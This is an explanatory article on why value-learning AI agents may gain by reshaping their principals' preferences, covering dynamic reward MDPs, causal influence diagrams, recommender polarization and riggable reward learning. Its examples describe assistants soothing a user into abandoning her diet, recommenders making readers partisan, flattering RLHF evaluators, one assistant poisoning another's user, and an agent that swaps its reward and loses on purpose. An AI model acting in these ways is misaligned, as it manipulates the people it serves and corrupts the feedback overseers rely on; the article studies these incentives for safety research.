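# Incentives for a value-learning agent to reshape its principal's preferences

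## What it means for an agent to learn preferences it can also change

A value-learning agent is a computer system that uses a person's behaviour or feedback to infer what they want, and then acts on the inference. The person it serves is its principal. Crude examples include a recommender that guesses at tastes from clicks and a chatbot trained on users' ratings.

Such a system also acts on the person it learns from. It selects what they read, what they hear about and what advice they get, and these choices can change what they want. An agent that scores well when its principal ends up satisfied can therefore raise its score either by delivering what the principal wanted or by bringing the principal to want something easier to deliver. Researchers call a change in someone's preferences over time a preference shift, or an induced preference shift if the agent's actions caused it.

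### Reward, policy and state

Most formal work on the subject borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. For an assistant that orders food for a household, the state is everything about the situation that matters for the next decision, such as the time of day, the contents of the fridge, and what people ate yesterday. An action might be ordering a salad or ordering nothing. A reward function scores each step by how good it was to take that action in that state and end up in the next one. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state the agent may encounter.

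A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards over the steps the agent takes into account.

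Once someone has fixed R, one policy is better than another if its expected total reward is higher. Choosing R is the hard part. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

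### Learning the reward from the principal

In value learning, the designer specifies only part of the reward function R, and the agent infers the rest from evidence about the principal. In the older version, inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches someone act, assumes that they act more or less optimally, and infers the reward function that would explain their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into a two-player game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot the function and the robot a reason to learn it.

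In their model the blank is a parameter, θ, which stands for the principal's preferences. R_θ is then the reward function by which a principal with preferences θ scores outcomes. Their own example is about office supplies. Let θ be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the principal cares for paperclips as against staples. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth

R_θ = θp + (1 − θ)q.

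The human goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human made two paperclips, θ is probably high and the robot should make 90 paperclips. If the robot's average estimate of θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, it should make 50 of each.

In the game's definition, θ is "static". It is drawn at random once, before play begins, and after that only the state of the world changes. The robot's actions can change what it believes about θ, but they can't change θ.

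Learning problems are normally set up with a fixed θ, and there are decent reasons for this. If θ doesn't change, the principal's choices on Monday and Friday are evidence about the same quantity, so the evidence accumulates. A fixed θ also let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs only the current state and its present belief about θ to act optimally. And because there is only one reward function, the question of which policy is best has a definite answer.

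A lot depends on the assumption that θ is fixed, though. Suppose the principal's θ is 0.5. The robot's best option is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50, while 90 paperclips would be worth only 45. Now suppose the robot can also move θ to 1 with a sales talk, an action the original game lacks. After the talk, 90 paperclips are worth 90 on the principal's new scale but still 45 on the old one. If the score follows the new scale, the talk nearly doubles it, even though the outcome is worse on the old scale.

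A fixed θ describes people poorly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect decades of findings against it from psychology and economics. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although both describe the same risk. After choosing between two things, they often come to value the chosen one more, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Hunger makes them impatient. These findings show that preferences can change, and that asking about them can be enough to change them, but they don't show that an AI system has changed anyone's preferences.

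*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that personalized assistants, like methods that align to one permanent set of values, make no allowance for the user changing. A personalized assistant keeps updating its picture of the user, but it takes whatever preferences it currently infers as its target.

### Alice and her assistant

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that preferences are fixed and use θ_t to represent the principal's preferences at time t. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and preferences given the current state, preferences and action. They call this model a dynamic reward MDP. In it, the same step can earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

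In their opening case, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food. A delivered burger is a failure under her initial preferences, θ_0, but a success under her later ones, θ_t.

So far the assistant may have had no part in the change, since people do abandon diets on their own. But Carroll and colleagues then suppose that the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than urging her daily to eat well. The best policy is now to disregard her first request, calm her down and support the unhealthy eating, and Alice really does end up satisfied.

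This is a thought experiment, and nobody reports having built such an assistant. It is useful because it shows how little has to go wrong. The assistant doesn't need to have a hostile goal, misjudge what Alice wants at any given moment, or lie to her. It does well on its objective, and the later Alice approves, though the earlier Alice might find the outcome horrifying. Which Alice the assistant ought to serve is a separate question, but the incentive to change her preferences exists as soon as the training objective relies on the later Alice's approval.

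A developer who looked only at satisfaction scores would not notice that a system had changed its users' preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022) write in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* that one can't tell whether an adaptive system is doing a really good job or has altered its users until they think it is.

### Preferences, beliefs, behaviour and reports

An assistant could change several things about Alice, and people loosely call all of them "manipulation". It could change her preferences, so that she no longer cares much about her health. It could change her beliefs, say by telling her that the fries are baked when they aren't, so that she still wants the same things but is wrong about how to get them. It could change only her behaviour by putting the salads on the fourth page of the menu, so that she orders a burger and wishes she hadn't. Or it could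 change only her reports, the ratings and comments from which it learns, by asking for a rating at the one time of day when she is sure to give five stars.

Only the first of these is a preference shift, but each of the others can lead to one. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes that European law on AI manipulation should cover preferences as well as behaviour. It stresses that people's preferences affect what they do, and that what they do comes to affect their preferences. A system may also alter someone's preferences today with no visible effect until much later, and a regulator who watches only behaviour will miss the change. Reports of preferences can affect the preferences too. Ashton and Franklin cite a 2012 experiment in which the researchers secretly altered participants' answers about their views. Many participants then changed their views to fit the altered answers.

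The separation matters when looking for evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with language models, distinguishes distorted beliefs, distorted value judgments and distorted actions. It found users who had acted on false beliefs that the model had validated, and users who regretted sending messages that the model had drafted for them, but no completed case of a distorted value judgment, the category nearest to a preference shift. This is weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because the method counts a case only if the user shows some recognition of harm within the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed has little reason to complain.

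Deceiving an evaluator is different from changing what the evaluator wants, even when both produce the same high rating. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information, since any of these may win the comparison. Suppose an evaluator wants correct answers but approves a wrong one because it sounded confident. Her θ hasn't changed, but the model has made her approval misleading evidence about it. If someone shows her the mistake, she will withdraw her approval.

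That suggests a rough test, which is to give the person the facts and see whether they return to their old verdict. The test works well enough in clear cases, but Alice's is not one of them. When the assistant soothed her, perhaps it persuaded her that fast food is less dangerous than she had feared. Her belief about burgers then changed, and so did her choice of dinner, while her underlying wish to stay alive and well stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call that a change of reward function. But suppose the reassurance was false, she ate accordingly for three years, and she shrugs when somebody finally tells her the truth. Her belief is now correct, yet she doesn't return to her old verdict. At some point in those three years, a change of belief became a change of preference, and it would be hard to say when.

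Existing learning methods don't separate lasting preferences from beliefs, moods and appetite either. They record how a person would evaluate an outcome now, which depends on all of these. Someone who has just finished breakfast will turn down a second one, and a naive learner could record that as a new dislike of breakfast. For this reason Carroll and colleagues let θ stand for the person's whole "cognitive state". They would prefer to model beliefs separately where possible, for example by scoring outcomes as the person would if their beliefs were correct, but then someone has to decide which beliefs are correct.

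### Where the question came from

The worry predates chatbots. It came up in theoretical work on how a person could delegate power to an agent more capable than themselves and keep it directed at what they value. If the agent's goal refers to something inside the person, the agent can act on that thing as it can on any other part of the world. The standard example is a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. An agent tasked with satisfying human wants could do so by handing it out. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, described a related conflict on the agent's side. An agent that is still learning its values already acts on the values it has, which gives it a motive to interfere with the learning.

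The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of both the paperclip and the Alice papers, popularized the question in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His example was the algorithm that selects content on social media, which designers typically have maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item it shows. Russell argued that the algorithm will do more than learn what each user likes: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The algorithm can more reliably find something that a predictable user will click on, and people with more extreme political views, he wrote, tend to be more predictable. He counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he still held that such algorithms will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably, but said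 only that this "may" be contributing to polarization.

This argument makes two claims that need different support. The first is that an objective like click-through rewards a system for changing people, if the system is able to. The second is that systems already in use are doing so, which only data from real platforms can settle. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, who quoted Russell's passage and asked *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted the first claim but doubted the second, because making people more predictable is hard. Any gain a current algorithm made that way would probably be lost in the noise, or be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they would click on anyway. The contributor also noted that an algorithm can get more clicks by introducing someone to a new YouTube channel, because they will then click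 on the follow-up videos. This gives the viewer information without necessarily changing what they want.

Unlike a click-maximizer, the agent Russell proposes has the sole objective of realizing human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. But *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists the plasticity of preferences among the unsolved problems of this design. The machine might gradually change a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as propaganda has long shaped people's wants to suit those in power. And if a person will want different things in 2035 than in 2022, the objective doesn't specify which preferences the machine should satisfy.

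## When changing someone's preferences pays: a causal definition

Russell's first claim, that click-through rewards a system for changing people, depends on whether the system's choices affect what people want and whether what they want affects the system's score. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) showed in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* how to use a graph to identify what an agent may have an incentive to observe or control. A group including some of the same researchers later developed this into a stricter definition.

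### Drawing the recommender's problem

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are variables. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. Decision nodes (usually drawn as squares) represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes (diamonds) represent the quantities whose sum it maximizes. The remaining nodes describe the agent's surroundings. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses.

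Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a system will behave if training makes it good at maximizing its objective. One of its examples is a recommender that chooses posts for a user based on a model of the user's initial opinions. The posts then affect the user's opinions, and the posts and the altered opinions together determine the number of clicks, which is the system's utility. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to use polarizing content to make the user click more predictably.

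The diagram contains no quantities. To calculate anything, we need a function for each node that determines its value from the nodes pointing to it and its own random factor. The agent supplies the function for the decision node, which is its policy. Once all the functions are in place, we can ask what the same user would have clicked on after seeing different posts.

### An illustration with two posts

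In an example with made-up numbers, a recommender shows a reader two posts, one after the other, and its utility is the number of clicks. A neutral reader clicks on news with probability 0.4 and on political posts with probability 0.3. A single political post turns the reader into a partisan, who clicks on political posts with probability 0.8 and still clicks on news with probability 0.4.

| Posts shown | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if the reader stayed neutral |
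|---|---|---|
| News, news | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| News, political | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Political, news | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Political, political | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The best policy is to show political posts twice, though a recommender that counted only the first click would show news. The last column shows where the gain comes from. If the reader's opinion stayed where news would have left it, two political posts would earn 0.6 clicks, 0.2 fewer than two news posts. The changed opinion adds 0.5, so the recommender's whole advantage of 0.3 over two news posts comes from making the reader a partisan. For the reader who first opened the app, the political posts are the least entertaining choice in the table.

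### Useful to control, and possible to control

An older concept, value of control, is about whether an agent would do better if it could set some variable X however it liked. In symbols, X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g],

where π is a policy, U is total utility, and U_g is the utility when a rule g of the agent's choosing replaces the function that normally determines X.

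In the example, the reader's opinion before the first post has positive value of control, because two political posts would earn 1.6 clicks instead of 1.1 if the recommender could make the reader a partisan in advance. But the recommender can't affect what the reader thought before opening the app. In the content-recommendation diagram of Everitt and colleagues, every node apart from the decision may have value of control, including the user's original opinions. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a chess example of the same problem. A chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it can't bring that about, so a concept that counts this as an incentive overstates what shapes the program's moves.

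An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable. The definition uses a nested counterfactual. In the recommender example, O is the reader's opinion after seeing the posts the recommender actually shows, and O_d is the opinion the reader would have had after seeing some other posts d. U_{O_d} is the number of clicks the actual posts would have earned from a reader with opinion O_d.

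For a variable X in general, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation c that can occur and some alternative decision d for which

E[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E[U | c].

Both expectations assume that the agent otherwise follows the optimal policy. In the two-post example, the optimal policy shows political posts twice and has an expected utility of 1.1. If d is showing news twice, U_{O_d} has an expected value of 0.6. This differs from 1.1, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the reader's opinion.

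Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same idea more simply in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects everything else. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X. Statisticians would call this change in utility a natural indirect effect, which is one kind of path-specific effect.

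### A test that needs only the arrows

One can often tell from the diagram alone, without numbers, whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In their recommender diagram, the user's influenced opinions meet this condition, and so, trivially, do the clicks. The original opinions do not, because no path leads to them from the choice of posts.

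The incentive requires a path from the decision to X and a path from X to utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the agent does, so X_d equals X. If no path leads from X to utility, changing X doesn't change utility. In either case, the two expectations in the definition are equal, whatever numbers one adds to the diagram.

Carey and colleagues point out that the system has an incentive to influence a user's opinions only if posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect the objective. A designer can do little about the first condition, but can choose an objective that removes the second. If the system is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, altered opinions no longer affect the objective. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on, without the effects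 of posts the user has read since.

The other half of the proof, that a path allows an incentive, is much weaker than it may sound. Carey and colleagues show this by constructing one model in which every variable on the path is 0 or 1 and copies the variable before it, and everything off the path is 0. Utility then equals whatever the agent chose, so the incentive is obvious. This proves only that some set of numbers would create the incentive, and the numbers in a given real system may not.

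The two-post example shows the difference. Suppose partisans click on political posts with probability 0.45 instead of 0.8. Two political posts now earn 0.75, and the best choice is two news posts, which earn 0.8. A partisan would click on those news posts as often as a neutral reader, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive over the reader's opinion. The arrows are unchanged, because political posts still make partisans and partisans still click on political posts more often than neutral readers do.

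Finding out which case applies requires numbers, or at least a simulation. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a system trained by Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, learned to polarize users with its early recommendations so that it could cater to the polarization later. The incentive was strong enough to affect the system's behaviour, but the researchers chose how easily the simulated users would change.

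The test has other limits, some of which Everitt and colleagues list. It gives only a yes or no, so it can't rank a strong incentive above a weak one. It also depends on getting the arrows right. Everitt and colleagues think this is easier here than in most causal work because many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. That seems true of the arrow from clicks to reward, which the designers specified, but it is much less true of the arrow from posts to opinions, which is a claim about people. One variable can also act as a proxy for another. Carey and colleagues warn that an incentive to control Y can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control X would, even if the agent has no incentive to control X.

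### From preferences to the score, by two routes

A person's preferences can lie between an agent's decision and its utility in two ways. On the evaluation path, preferences determine what score an outcome gets. On the behaviour path, they determine what the person does, which affects the outcomes that count toward the score.

Carroll and colleagues describe a case where the evaluation path operates. An assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. Bob initially scores seeing the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. After he is converted, he scores seeing them at 100. If each round is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three rounds of conspiracy theories total 100 (−100 + 100 + 100), while three rounds of being left alone total 30. The gain comes from the change in how Bob scores the same content, and doesn't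 require him to do anything.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the behaviour path with an example from Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. A robot helps a person who can put onions into pots or carry finished soups to the counter on plates. The person comes to like whichever job they do. Let θ be the weight they put on onions, with 1 − θ on plates. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0. The person starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates, and the robot scores the whole game by that initial preference.

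Scoring outcomes by a fixed standard closes the evaluation path, since nothing the robot does to θ can change an outcome's score, but it leaves the behaviour path open. Suppose the person, on the way back from the far side of the kitchen, thinks of dropping an onion into a pot because it's hardly any trouble. Doing so would move θ to 1/2, making them more interested in onions and leading them to prefer a way of working that involves fewer plates. This is a loss by the initial preference, so the robot has a reason to block the onion, even though adding it would have helped the team.

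Clicks are a poor example for telling the two paths apart, because a click is both the reader's action and the post's score.

### Incentives, intentions and side effects

An agent can also change people's preferences without gaining anything by it. Suppose a music service has each new listener fill in a questionnaire, and scores its recommender on how well the picks match the answers. Accurate picks make one listener fonder of the music she named, and any recommender that did this job well would have the same effect on her. But the score depends on answers she has already given, so there is no causal path from her new fondness to the recommender's utility. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from the instrumental control incentive, even when every optimal policy produces them.

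If the service also rewarded the recommender for renewed subscriptions, and fond listeners renewed more often, the listener's fondness would be on a behaviour path. The recommender might then have an incentive to cultivate it. Her experience could be the same in both cases.

An intention, unlike an incentive, concerns a particular agent's reasons for choosing as it did. An incentive belongs to a decision problem, meaning an objective together with an environment, and it can exist even if no system is ever clever enough to act on it. In their post, Everitt and colleagues mention a test for intention from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if its decision had no effect on the variable.

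With the original numbers, the two-post recommender would have chosen different posts if the reader always stayed neutral, because two news posts would then earn 0.8 expected clicks and two political posts only 0.6. Now suppose neutral readers like political posts better and click on them with probability 0.5. Two political posts earn 1.3 expected clicks, and 0.3 of that comes from the changed opinion, so there is still an instrumental control incentive. But if the reader stayed neutral, the political posts would earn 1.0 and still beat the news. The recommender would have shown the same posts either way, so by this test it doesn't choose them in order to influence the reader.

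*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends the idea from intending to influence a variable to intending a particular outcome. A recommender can then intend the reader to become partisan, not just intend to influence the reader's opinion. The paper also corrects Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending an outcome, which relies too heavily on what would be best for the agent. In the running example, an algorithm would do best if the user fell asleep, something it can't influence. By the older definition, it intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user does fall asleep.

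### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues think that leaving out side effects makes a definition too narrow. Theirs starts from the question of what an agent's influence is relative to, and their answer is inaction. They assume that the agent has an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. The principal's preferences will still change in some way under this policy, and since chance plays a part, the result is a probability distribution over sequences θ_0, θ_1, and so on. They call it the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the principal's preferences if it leads to any other distribution. An objective gives an incentive for influence if every policy π* that is optimal for it does so:

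P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop),

where H is the number of steps.

On this definition, the music recommender has an incentive to influence its listener unless she would have grown just as fond of the music without it. Carroll and colleagues give a more extreme example, an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. The agent's utility doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but if random actions happen to change the principal's preferences, the objective still gives an incentive for influence, because any agent that optimizes it successfully will change them.

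Calling this an incentive is a little odd, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work would call it an accidental side effect. They include it because methods that remove only the direct incentive assume that accidental changes are fairly harmless. That assumption looks doubtful in many real settings, and it failed in a simulated recommender they cite from earlier research.

The broader definition misses some cases that meet the narrower one. The instrumental control incentive requires only that the two expectations differ, in either direction. In the two-post example, suppose partisanship puts readers off, so that partisans click on political posts with probability 0.45 and on news with probability 0.1. The best policy is to show news twice, for 0.8 expected clicks. The same posts would earn 0.5 if the reader turned partisan after the first, so the recommender has an instrumental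 control incentive over the reader's opinion. Its incentive is to keep the reader neutral. If the reader would also have stayed neutral under inaction, there is no influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, and so no incentive for influence.

Something similar can happen when preferences would have shifted anyway. If the reader's friends were about to turn them into a partisan that afternoon, a recommender that profits from partisanship may change nothing relative to inaction. The comparison also depends on what counts as inaction. A recommender has to show something, and if the default feed is full of political posts, the reader becomes a partisan even in the baseline case. Researchers disagree about whether inaction is a suitable baseline at all.

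Both definitions also depend on what every optimal policy does. If two policies are tied for best and only one changes the principal's preferences, there may be no incentive under either definition, yet training could produce the policy that changes them. Neither definition depends on whether the change is harmful, so a language tutor whose pupil comes to love Portuguese may satisfy both.

The choice of definition depends on the question. For redesigning an objective, the instrumental control incentive is the better tool because it isolates whether the agent gains by changing people's preferences. Someone about to release a system to the public wants to know whether those preferences will end up different, which can happen even if the objective passes the path test.

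### Several decisions, several agents

The path test applies to a single decision, while most systems make many. In the two-post example, both posts counted as one decision. Everitt and colleagues say that combining decisions this way works for a single agent, but it then becomes impossible to tell which decision an incentive belongs to. The alternative is to examine one decision and assume all the others follow fixed rules, although in reality they may adapt.

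*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates an older concept, under which one decision strategically relies on another if changing the rule for the other can make a previously optimal rule for the first no longer optimal. Suppose the recommender has to pick its second post without knowing what the first one was. The best second post is news if the first was news (0.4 against 0.3), but political if the first was political (0.8 against 0.4). The second decision therefore strategically relies on the first, and studying it with the first fixed at news would miss the gain from partisanship.

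*MONA* (2025) applies the path test to reinforcement learning one action at a time. An ordinary agent may have control incentives over every later state and reward. MONA trains an agent to optimize only the current step, with an overseer's approval as part of its reward. This agent may have control incentives over the current step's state, reward and approval, but not over later states and rewards. If the state includes a user's preferences, the agent has no incentive to shift them for a benefit that comes only later, but it may still have an incentive to shift them for an immediate benefit.

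The single-agent test can go wrong when there is more than one agent. Everitt and colleagues give the example of actor-critic training, where an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score for the action itself, not for its consequences, so no path runs from the action through the state of the world to the actor's utility, and the actor passes the test. But training has taught the critic to predict the real reward, which does depend on the state, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state. Similarly, a recommender that earns predicted clicks could pass the test and still act as if it were trying to change readers' opinions, if its click model had learned from readers whose opinions earlier posts had already changed.

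*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes causal models of behaviour for assuming that other agents' decisions don't affect an agent's utility, when real systems interact with people and with each other. The usual remedy, which *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains, is a multi-agent influence diagram, in which several agents make decisions in response to one another. One then looks for an equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, this becomes exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows. Single-agent diagrams are also still used. For instance, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies them to the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

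Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, gives an example in which two people each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines, and they want different proportions of two types. Each assistant learns its own user's preferences by watching what people ask for. One assistant can poison the other assistant's user, who then gives no feedback, so the other assistant learns the wrong thing. The victim's preferences don't change, but the poisoner gains because the victim's behaviour would have taught the other assistant what to do. Under Ward's definition, an agent manipulates someone if it has an incentive to influence their action and the influence leaves them worse off. Like Carroll and colleagues, he includes influence that is only a side effect.

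His proposed remedy is for each assistant to assume that all people want similar things. It can then learn about its own person by watching the other person, which gives it a reason to leave the other person in a condition it can learn from. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this is temporary at best, because the assistant will eventually learn all it can and then have no use for the other person's honest feedback. Ward agreed that this was a problem and wasn't sure he endorsed the assumption himself.

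## Learning methods whose outcome the agent can steer

In Ward's vaccine example, one assistant gains by spoiling what another assistant learns about its user. An assistant may also gain by steering its own learning. If its score depends on the reward function it learns, it scores highest by learning one that gives high rewards.

An agent can steer what it learns when it acts while still learning. Developers often separate the two by first fitting a reward function to people's feedback and then training a system to maximize it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies an agent that learns and acts at the same time, so its actions can affect the feedback it learns from.

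Their running example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, and whose only decision is which parent to ask. That parent's answer determines whether the child's reward function is R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, or R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the child gets 10 if it learns R_B and only 1 if it learns R_D.

In the formal version, a history h_n is the complete record of the agent's n actions and the observations that followed them. A learning process ρ is a rule that gives each reward function a probability in light of the history, written P(R | h_n, ρ). The value of a policy π is then

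V(π) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) R(h_n),

where ξ is the agent's prior belief about its environment. The history enters this formula both as the thing to be scored, in R(h_n), and as the thing that determines the scoring, in P(R | h_n, ρ). An agent can therefore raise V by doing well on a given reward function or by making an easier one more probable.

### When asking amounts to choosing

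Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is hardly learning, since the child determines its career by choosing which parent to ask. They call such a process riggable.

A process is unriggable if the agent can't change the reward function it expects to end up with. Let e_ρ(h_n) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h_n. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history h_m, the sum

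Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) e_ρ(h_n)

is the same for every policy π.

If the child thinks that all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent says "banker" with probability 1/2. The expected reward function is (R_B + R_D)/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the answer, although the child can't tell beforehand which answer it will get.

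Armstrong and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if it rules this out too. The environment must settle which reward function is right, or at least how probable each one is, and the history may only serve as evidence about the environment. Formally, there has to be some η that gives each reward function a probability in each environment μ, such that for every reward function and every history

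P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h_n, ξ).

A child meets this condition if it is certain that its parents agree and unsure only about what they agree on. It can find out by asking either parent.

With four equally likely combinations, no such η exists. In one of the four worlds, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother becomes certain of R_B while this world is still possible, so R_B must be right in this world with probability 1. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from its father becomes certain of R_D, so R_D must also be right in this world with probability 1, which is a contradiction.

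Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because nobody can expect evidence to move their beliefs in a chosen direction. A child who thinks there is an even chance that both parents favour banking may later be sure of it or sure of the opposite. But the average of those later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, remains one half whatever the child plans to ask. In the formula, averaging P(μ | h_n, ξ) over the possible histories gives P(μ | h_m, ξ). If the reward function depends only on μ, its expected value does not depend on π either.

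### Giving up reward to get the right answer

A riggable learning process can make an agent act badly according to every reward function it might learn. In the earlier example, the child's mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother now loses the child one point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it would then learn R_B and score 10 − 1 = 9, while if it asked its father, it would learn R_D and score only 1. Yet asking the father is better under both R_B (10 against 9) and R_D (1 against 0).

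Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that every riggable process would lead to it after a suitable relabelling. A relabelling keeps the learning process but replaces the original reward functions with others, in a way that preserves mixtures between them. A riggable process may therefore work well with its original reward functions, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely the reward functions that lead to the sacrifice are in practice.

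They then ran the example on a grid of twelve squares. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east, with money directly to the north and a stethoscope directly to the south. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and every move reduces the reward by 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits tells it which reward function is correct. If it visits neither, each reward function keeps a probability of 1/2.

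The researchers trained two agents with Q-learning and repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup. The standard agent used the learning process just described. The other agent treated whatever the mother would say if asked as the correct reward function, whether or not it asked her. The researchers counted the mother's answer as the truth, so the standard agent has a nominal value, measured by the reward function it learned, and a true value, measured by the mother's.

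| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best policy | Nominal value | True value | Value for the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visit the father, then act on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
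| Both agree, either answer equally likely | Visit the father, then act on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them both. It could predict the answer, but hearing it would make R_D certain, and after a trip to the father the agent could earn at most 0.7. If it asks neither parent, R_B stays at even odds, and taking the money has a nominal value of 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move). By the true reward function, it has earned nothing and wasted a step. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the same agent walks five squares instead of one to hear an answer it could already predict.

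These results show what the definitions imply on a grid the researchers built to have these properties. They don't show how many real learning methods are riggable. Armstrong and colleagues suspect that many are, and write that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable". That would include any assistant that keeps taking corrections from its user.

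On the grid, the agent steers its learning by choosing whom to ask, or by not asking, and nobody's preferences change. But an assistant that treats its principal's later answer as settling what to maximize can also rig the process by changing the principal's preferences. The assistant that soothed Alice, the woman who had asked for help with her diet, did this.

### Reversing what the agent learns

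Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong, as another of their examples shows. An agent is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, it plays white and earns reward if white wins. If the coin lands tails, it plays black and earns reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. The process is unriggable because the reward function that favours white has a probability of 1/2 with or without the swap. After a swap, though, the agent earns its reward by losing. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and deliberately loses.

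Unriggability restricts only the average reward function. An agent can still change which reward function goes with which situation, and here that is enough to reverse the designers' purpose.

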